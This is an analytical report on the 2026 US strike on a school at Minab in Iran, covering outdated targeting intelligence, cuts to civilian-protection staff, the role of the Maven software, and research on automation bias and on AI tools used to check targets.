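The age of the intelligence alone should still have worried the commanders. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If 2% of buildings change use each year, as in the earlier example about old target records, a ten-year-old entry has about an 18% chance of being wrong. By the formula for acting on uncertain claims, a strike on that evidence does more good than harm on average only if the harm from a mistaken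 strike is less than about four and a half times the good from a correct one. Few people would accept a strike on those terms if the building had a playground beside it.

Analysts had been updating records before the war, starting with mobile targets and the most threatening sites. That order is easy to defend, since missile launchers move. But it left fixed sites such as the one at Minab largely unchecked, on the assumption that they hadn't changed.

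Reviewers may have had one more chance to check the Minab targets. Albergotti's sources said people usually review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything seems odd, they can request software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Because reviewers request the comparison only when they are already suspicious, it isn't run when nobody suspects a problem, which is when it would be most useful.

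It is also unclear whether intelligence agencies vetted the target, a step that commanders may skip. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. ProPublica asks whether the school was on the no-strike list.

The United States and Israel were not responding to an emergency when they set the date of the attack, and that date created the pressure to finalise targets quickly. Officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished the operation from fighting in which forces have no time to plan. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she told Bloomberg, especially when a state starts the operation by choice.

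### Cuts to the civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and later assigned around 200 people to it, according to ProPublica. Teams at regional commands were to check and update the no-strike list and, before a campaign, map where civilians lived and worked. After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, the Pentagon cut about 90% of this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign.

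No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike, officials told Bloomberg. The rules did not require such a review. The officials thought a review could have reduced the risk. That seems likely, because people who map schools and clinics would normally start from public maps and local records instead of the target database. Their review would have been closer to an independent check than another officer reading the same file.

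If ten specialists divided the 1,000 first-day targets and spent 30 minutes on each, they would need 50 hours apiece, or a little over six working days. One person would need more than 60 working days. Former officials told ProPublica that orders to draw up a possible Iran campaign probably came months before the war, so a team of ten could have finished in time if it had access to the list and few other duties.

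Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Hesitation is a fair concern in a fast-moving battle, but less so for a fixed building on a list drawn up in advance, where even a week's delay would probably have made little difference.

Most of ProPublica's sources worked on the programme or lost their jobs in the cuts, so they have reason to think well of it. The old team also never faced a list this long. Still, that team compared targets with what civilians could see on a map, and this kind of check would have revealed the school.

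### Human error or too much trust in AI

Explanations of the strike have changed as more officials have talked. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two days later, President Donald Trump said Iran was responsible. By 11 March, preliminary findings pointed to outdated data. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), reports that week described Central Command officers creating the target coordinates from old DIA data.

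Critics meanwhile suspected AI, and on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Six days later Albergotti reported that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them.

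Over the summer, reporters also reported on the 2019 note, the old images and the alerts that commanders had set aside. All of these still point to mistakes by people and badly connected databases. In September, Bloomberg, which had spoken to more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that Pentagon investigators had also found an over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

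Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting weak intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. After the strike, the company built a function to re-examine intelligence and flag mistakes that reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that Maven was supposed to provide one in February.

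Some headlines went further than the evidence. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain", but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence, a rushed schedule and staff cuts.

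The March and September accounts are compatible, because one concerns how the site got the wrong label and the other concerns why nobody corrected it. People mislabeled the site long before Maven was used for this war, so the school might well have been on the list without Maven. But a wrong label does harm only if nobody corrects it, and staff who believe that software is screening for old data have less reason to do so themselves. Experiments on automation bias test this kind of reliance directly.

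Maven may also have made the school more likely to be struck on the first day, if the old, mistaken label raised the school's rank. Officials told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those Maven recommended for the first day. Nobody has published how the ranking worked, and a human planner using the same label might have ranked the site just as high, since planners wanted to hit the Guard's naval units early.

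All of this rests on anonymous sources who may have something to protect. Officers who approved the target might prefer to share the blame with a machine, and Palantir's business depends on avoiding blame. The reports are also less independent than they appear. The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report mentions a reply that the DIA gave to Bloomberg, so the newspaper's report and Bloomberg's September investigation may share some reporting.

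If the targeting platform did warn that the data was old, as CNN reported, then senior commanders trusted the software too little at that point, even though other staff relied on it too much. A senior officer may have dismissed the alert early on, and people at later stages may have seen an approved target with no alert and assumed that the system had found nothing wrong. The investigators have interviewed the people involved and should know whether this happened.

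Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, held the command responsible, telling the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill such jobs. If he is right, the shortage of skilled reviewers began long before the 2025 cuts or the adoption of AI.

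A few months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People approved the target at Minab, so the strike would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

### The report that the Pentagon has not released

The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site, an official told the Associated Press (2026). After a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and expected it to take months, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation.

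His findings reached Central Command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. An official said the further delay was needed to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

The DIA would normally also review all available intelligence after such a strike. As of early July nobody had ordered that review. One source said it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

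Central Command also let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Officers choosing the next targets from the same database may therefore not have heard which entries had proved unreliable or why.

Congress has pressed for the findings several times. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. The next day, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

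Before the Pentagon published a conclusion, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, a duty that Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also sets out. The mission's report is not binding, and the mission lacked the Pentagon's records, which would show what checks were feasible and who decided against them.

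In October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers nevertheless planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon officially described the investigation as ongoing. As of 4 December, there was still no sign that the report had been released.

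A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by describing the investigation as unfinished. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. The Senate's draft is also intended to force the release of the Minab report, along with other investigations into civilian harm.

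Democrats are preparing wide-ranging investigations of the war for January, when they take control of Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*. Their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas, unlike the senators who wrote letters in the summer. The most useful records to request would be the alerts on the Minab entry, the name of the officer who approved the entry despite them, and whatever Maven displayed to the people who later reviewed it.

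## Experiments on people checking machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes, because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong. Pentagon investigators reportedly found that some staff relied too much on Maven before the Minab strike, but one strike can't show how common the problem is. In a typical experiment, a participant makes a judgement, sees a computer's advice and gives a final answer. The researchers then count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, since both are failures of the check.

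### West Point cadets and the public

The most direct evidence on future American officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public's answers came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

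Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, but in both cases they chose at random, with equal odds, whether the advice was right.

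These are the results for the easier rounds in which the advice came from AI:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer (automation bias) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer (algorithm aversion) | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public, and about the same amount of algorithm aversion. The percentages in the first row are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The gap is probably real, though the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

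The aversion figures are harder to interpret. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, of which four in every nine, or about 524, were meant to include AI advice. The table covers 516 rounds, nearly all of these, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Those cadets had no reason to switch answers, but the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched. Much of the 44% may therefore reflect correct first answers rather than distrust. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

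The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but accept that they can't prove it. All cadets at West Point study military decision-making and learn the basics of AI. But the cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, who did little better than guessing, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets also all attended one American academy and answered three years after the public, when chatbots had become common. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but not for country or year. They also found no link between a person's background in AI and their mistakes, which counts against the idea that AI lessons made the difference. A better test would give the training to a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

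Ignoring the AI was also a good strategy in this experiment, because its advice was worthless. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, a cadet who scored 77% alone would have scored 18 percentage points lower by ignoring it than by following it. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets would trust a good system enough.

### Knowing a little about AI

The public sample came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

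The results roughly followed that curve. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the curve doesn't show how well people could tell when the AI was wrong. There is also little data at the top end, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

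The West Point results support this only in part. The cadets knew much more about AI than the public sample and followed less bad advice, as the curve would predict. But within each group, people with more background in AI did not make fewer mistakes. That analysis covered only 870 rounds, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. For now, it is doubtful that a short course in AI would help, because if the original curve is right, the course might move a complete beginner to the level at which people defer most.

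### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its answer, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random half the time. Participants had no time limit and were not told whether they had been right.

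The robot introduced itself to participants as fallible. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants still reversed their judgement in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. Their first answers were right 72% of the time in the laboratory and 65% online. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54% in the laboratory and 41% online, where random guessing would have given 50%.

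Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to simulate real targeting. An analyst who doubted the software could normally look at the picture again, but these participants had only a fading memory of it. The researchers compared a lifelike robot with simpler ones and found little difference, but they did not include a human adviser. Some of the effect may therefore be people's ordinary tendency to defer to a partner who seems sure.

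Later work with soldiers suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes a replica of a real military targeting system. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints its summary of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion and led people to consider the recommendations more carefully.

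These results are compatible if people rely on a machine when they doubt themselves and resist it when they can imagine the harm a mistake could cause. In Holbrook's experiments, participants who deferred to the machine had been less sure of their first answers than those who did not. A tired analyst looking at a blurred image that may show a school would have reasons both to rely on the machine and to resist it. Reducing aversion to AI advice helps only if the advice is good, because a soldier who becomes more willing to accept it may also accept more of its errors.

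### When a person and an AI work together

An imperfect reviewer can still improve the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for such improvement across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the AI's accuracy and the time allowed varied between studies. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

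People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread), enough for an average person with AI to beat about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, because people often reduced the AI's advantage.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks, with these accuracy rates for two of them:

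| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at identifying birds can probably also tell when the AI has misidentified one. With the hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, so they had no sound basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, people and AI together scored 0.46 higher than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

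*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022–23, so better systems might have been reducing it. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It examined 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

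That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model check more, but they warn that models from different companies may make similar errors. The update is useful but unconfirmed evidence.

A higher AI score isn't always enough reason for an army to remove the person, because these averages usually treat all mistakes alike. A reviewer who wrongly questions ten empty warehouses but saves one school may lower the average score and still have done the job well. The update is more useful for deciding how to divide the work. It found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. For example, software might search thousands of images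 for trucks while a person who knows the district judges whether the building behind them is a bakery.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If software estimates that a strike would kill three civilians, a reviewer might raise the figure to five when a fresh estimate would have been 20. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that the models' suggestions can speed up work but also introduce this bias.

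Better machines can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research in which participants made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because checks seldom find anything wrong when errors are rare. If each check takes five minutes, a perfect reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes when 1 recommendation in 10 is wrong, but only about every 17 hours when 1 in 200 is wrong.

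In a bad case, reviewers could relax so much after the software improves that more errors get through. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. If a new version gets only 50 wrong but reviewers catch 40% of them, 30 get through. A manager who looked only at the software's accuracy would wrongly think the process had become safer.

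Time pressure probably worsens over-reliance on AI advice, but the aircraft experiments don't isolate its effect. In the harder rounds of the nine-country survey, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but they had less time and could also see less of the aircraft. Holbrook's participants had no time limit and still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. Extra time helps a reviewer who can use it to examine new evidence, such as a second photograph, but may do little otherwise.

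*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models may worsen automation bias because their answers are fluent and persuasive. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers. Participants had a set time to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and could also use a search engine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results for the 77 participants. Those who relied most on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs without trying to understand the task. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. Careful participants read the task closely and worked through the material in small steps. The researchers did not assign these habits, so copying may be a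 sign of overreliance rather than its cause.

Shared responsibility may also weaken checking. An analyst may assume that the software has screened the data, while a commander assumes that the analyst has. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns of a force in which no one fully accepts accountability when AI is wrong. The concern is plausible, but the article is commentary, and the aircraft and drone experiments tested people one at a time. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step. These could show whether reviewers check less carefully when they know someone else will check next.

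### What helps people catch errors

The obvious defence against anchoring is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites earlier research showing that, in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also answered first, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first gives reviewers an independent opinion, but they still need a reason to stand by it. Answering first also leaves a record of any disagreement with the machine, which a supervisor can use to decide which cases to review again.

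Another approach is to make people explain their choice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. Staff in a busy headquarters might respond by pasting the same reason into every form.

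These methods have also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three ways of forcing people to think did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research in which such methods made automation bias worse. It also warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors, who can stop paying attention to warnings that appear too often.

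*AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. An explanation such as "this building matches known weapons stores" gives a reviewer little to check, whereas a reviewer can compare a dated photograph with the loading bay circled to a newer one in seconds. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations in 2024, but in their 2026 update people improved more with AI when it gave explanations. The later studies may have used better explanations or differed in other ways.

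Telling people that a machine is uncertain has rarely helped in experiments. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". A general warning doesn't help a reader decide which sentence to doubt, but more specific information might. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Responding to such a description makes sense if it is true. In the experiment it had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from it, and a false assurance about real software could mislead them in the same way.

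Managers could also plant known errors among real recommendations and see who catches them, much as researchers plant falsehoods in a chatbot's answers. This would measure vigilance, but the chatbot experiment did not test whether it also improves vigilance. The measurement would be rough. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove every missed error before it reached a crew.

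Training is the easiest remedy for armies to adopt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it along with better design and procedures, and its case studies include accidents in Army and Navy air defence. The West Point comparison makes training look promising, but every cadet had received it, so nobody can tell which lessons helped, if any did.

All of these remedies take time. Spending three minutes writing a reason for each target adds 50 hours to the review of a list of 1,000. Having reviewers judge every target before they see the AI's answer would take 500 hours at the earlier rate of 30 minutes per target, because they have to do the whole task themselves. As a compromise, reviewers could judge a random 100 targets this way and spend two minutes on each of the others, for a total of 80 hours. Like a random sample in vetting, the 100 would mainly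 show how many errors to expect among the rest.

### From volunteers to working officers

The volunteers in these experiments had almost nothing at stake. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course and spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey. Holbrook's participants said they took the simulation seriously, and they were more reluctant to reverse a judgement that the people in the image were civilians, but no lives were at risk. Real consequences might make people check more carefully or frighten them into following whatever advice seems easiest to defend afterwards.

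Machine advice can sway even experienced professionals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites flight crews who followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. Still, the bird experiment suggests that expertise helps when the expert knows more than the machine. An analyst who has studied one port for ten years might catch errors there but miss similar errors in an unfamiliar city.

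People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a system, which a 12-minute survey can't capture. According to the same book, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. Reviewers in a military unit might learn where the software is weak, or they might stop checking after months without an obvious mistake.

Workload and rank are probably the largest differences between the survey and real operations. Cadets who rejected the AI's answer in the survey didn't have to justify this to a senior officer who wanted more targets that day. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can also require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior commanders. They reason similarly about Israel's Lavender system, doubting early reports that operators had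 only seconds for each decision and attributing the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. Even if they are wrong about the time available, an experiment on individual judgement can't show what people do when their orders favour speed.

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment distinguishes how these systems influence a person's response to a recommendation from how they increase the number and speed of attacks. The experiments mostly address the first effect. An officer who follows 8% of bad recommendations lets through 8 errors when given 100 bad recommendations and 80 when given 1,000, despite being just as careful.

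Participants in the laboratory also have better evidence than a reviewer can usually expect. In the easier aircraft rounds, a careful person could spot wrong advice by looking at the picture. At Minab, the database that a reviewer would have consulted was wrong.

The aircraft experiments measured what people do with advice they receive, but not whether people overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning, which may also have happened at Minab. To test for this, researchers could give officers a set of target files, have the software flag most of the outdated ones, and count how many of the remaining outdated files the officers find.

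## Using AI as the checker, and proposals for better review

Armies can also use software to look for reasons not to strike. Public maps and recent satellite images showed a school at Minab, but apparently nobody compared them with the target database in time. A program could make that comparison for every target on a list of thousands, which few headquarters have the staff to do by hand. This would strengthen review if the software caught errors that people miss without raising so many false alarms that reviewers stopped reading its warnings.

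### Four jobs for a software reviewer

| Use | Input | Output | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing imagery | The picture in the target file and the newest one | A list of differences, outlined on both pictures | Whether a new wall or playground means the building has a new use |
| Matching public sources | The target's location and description, plus online maps and business listings | Any listing that conflicts with the description | Whether the listing is genuine, current and about this building |
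| Tracing claims | A report and its source documents | The passage behind each claim, or a note that there is none | Whether the passage supports the wording, and whether the source is reliable |
| Suggesting rival explanations | The evidence, without the analyst's conclusion | Other explanations, and what evidence would help choose between them | How likely each one is, and whether to wait for more evidence |

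There seem to be no public figures on how accurately military software compares old and new satellite pictures. The nearest evidence is from *ACT as Human* (2025), which tested AI models that flagged possible wrong labels for people to check in six collections of more ordinary images and text. False alarms came to about 5–15% of each collection. At a similar rate, a list of 1,000 targets would produce 50 to 150 false alarms, which one reviewer could clear in 4 to 13 hours at five minutes each. That is little enough time to run the comparison on every target, including those that nobody finds suspicious.

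Some false alarms will describe things that aren't in the picture. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini searched screenshots for design faults and had false-alarm rates of about 18% and 17%, compared with 0–14% for human inspectors. Gemini reported alignment faults that did not exist. Comparing pictures also can't reveal that a clinic has moved into an old barracks if the outside looks the same.

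A map or business listing might show that clinic. It would have shown the school at Minab, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports accuracy on a similar task. The team's software split each AI-written sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while people recruited online averaged 75.1% without its help.

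The people were more useful where the software was unsure. On 280 such sentences, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the software 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them the search results and quotations the software had found raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the software's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. A reviewer should therefore see the map with the school on it, without a score. Even the search results and quotations helped less as people became better at the task, so a unit would have to keep measuring whether such evidence still helped.

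An enemy that knows about the check could list a barracks as a clinic, so a conflicting listing should make someone look again, not automatically cancel the strike. A map that shows no school also doesn't prove that there isn't one.

The strongest evidence is for tracing claims to their sources, although it comes from debt collection. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for courts that must check whether a creditor's paperwork meets the law. The tool first finds passages relevant to each legal requirement. It then checks that each quotation appears in the original file, discards any that don't, and then writes a recommendation.

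The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Students with the tool judged the average requirement correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and were 26% faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

If the Chinese ship's manifest mentioned no nuclear components, this method would have found no passage in it to support the analyst's main claim. But an intelligence report doesn't start with a fixed list of requirements, as a court does. A report's citations could all be accurate even if the analyst never saw a corrected manifest. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all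 ones he had made by deleting information.

There is less evidence on rival explanations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. Reviewers may settle for whatever is on the software's list. An analyst could reduce this risk by writing down her own explanations first, then asking the software for any she had missed. Once someone has suggested that a building might be a bakery, she can easily judge whether that is plausible.

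### False alarms and ignored warnings

Researchers have tested AI critics mostly on code and academic papers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports an early trial at OpenAI in which AI critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also invented bugs, which could mislead people into new mistakes. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

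*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. To measure how many mistakes it missed, the researchers inserted 90 of their own, and the checker found 60% of them.

Flags would be right less often on a target list, because errors should be rarer there than in those papers, which had more than four confirmed mistakes each. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 errors, and a checker flags 60% of them along with 10% of the sound targets. It flags 30 wrong targets and 95 sound ones, so about one flag in four is right. A reviewer who picked targets at random would find an error in one out of 20. But the checker would miss the other 20 wrong targets, and staff might examine those less closely than they would without the checker.

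Reviewers also have to act on their doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, and noticed large errors more often than small ones. Yet they rarely changed their own ratings. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep specialists who used AI for quality control accepted some of its false alarms. A headquarters could reduce both problems by holding each flagged target until a named person has looked at the evidence and written down why the flag is right or wrong.

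### How often different models make the same mistake

Staff could add a second model to catch missed errors. How much this helps depends on whether the two models err on the same cases. Researchers express this as a correlation, which is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

Several studies from 2026 measured it on different tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* used rough numerical estimates, *LLMs as a Jury* used reasoning problems, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* used forecasts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models choose the better of two answers.

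| Task | Correlation when the same model answers again | Correlation between different models |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Forecasts | – | 0.77 |
| Choosing the better answer | – | 0.56 |

A different model is a better second reader than the same one, but its errors are far from independent of the first model's. The last row covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err on 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide on about 0.6% of cases. At the higher rate they would coincide on about 5%, so the second judge would miss about six in ten of the first one's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues calculate that all three models together are equivalent to about 1.4 independent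 judges.

Buying the two most accurate models may be a poor way to get an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer errors with small, weaker ones. Yet a mixed group of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

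The rule for combining the models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Litvak instead counted an error as found if any system reported it. His best AI reviewer found 71 of the 100 planted errors and his worst found 30, but the systems together found 93.

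A majority vote discards a correct objection if only one model raises it. Passing every objection to a person keeps it but also produces more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If five models each wrongly flag 10% of sound targets, and their false alarms are independent, together they will flag 41% of sound targets.

The correlations are only a rough guide to military work, because all of them come from other tasks and some come from older or smaller models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) also found that models can appear to share a gap in knowledge when they merely prefer the same answer letter in a multiple-choice test. People share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters, but the errors of analysts who trained together and read the same classified reports may be more strongly correlated.

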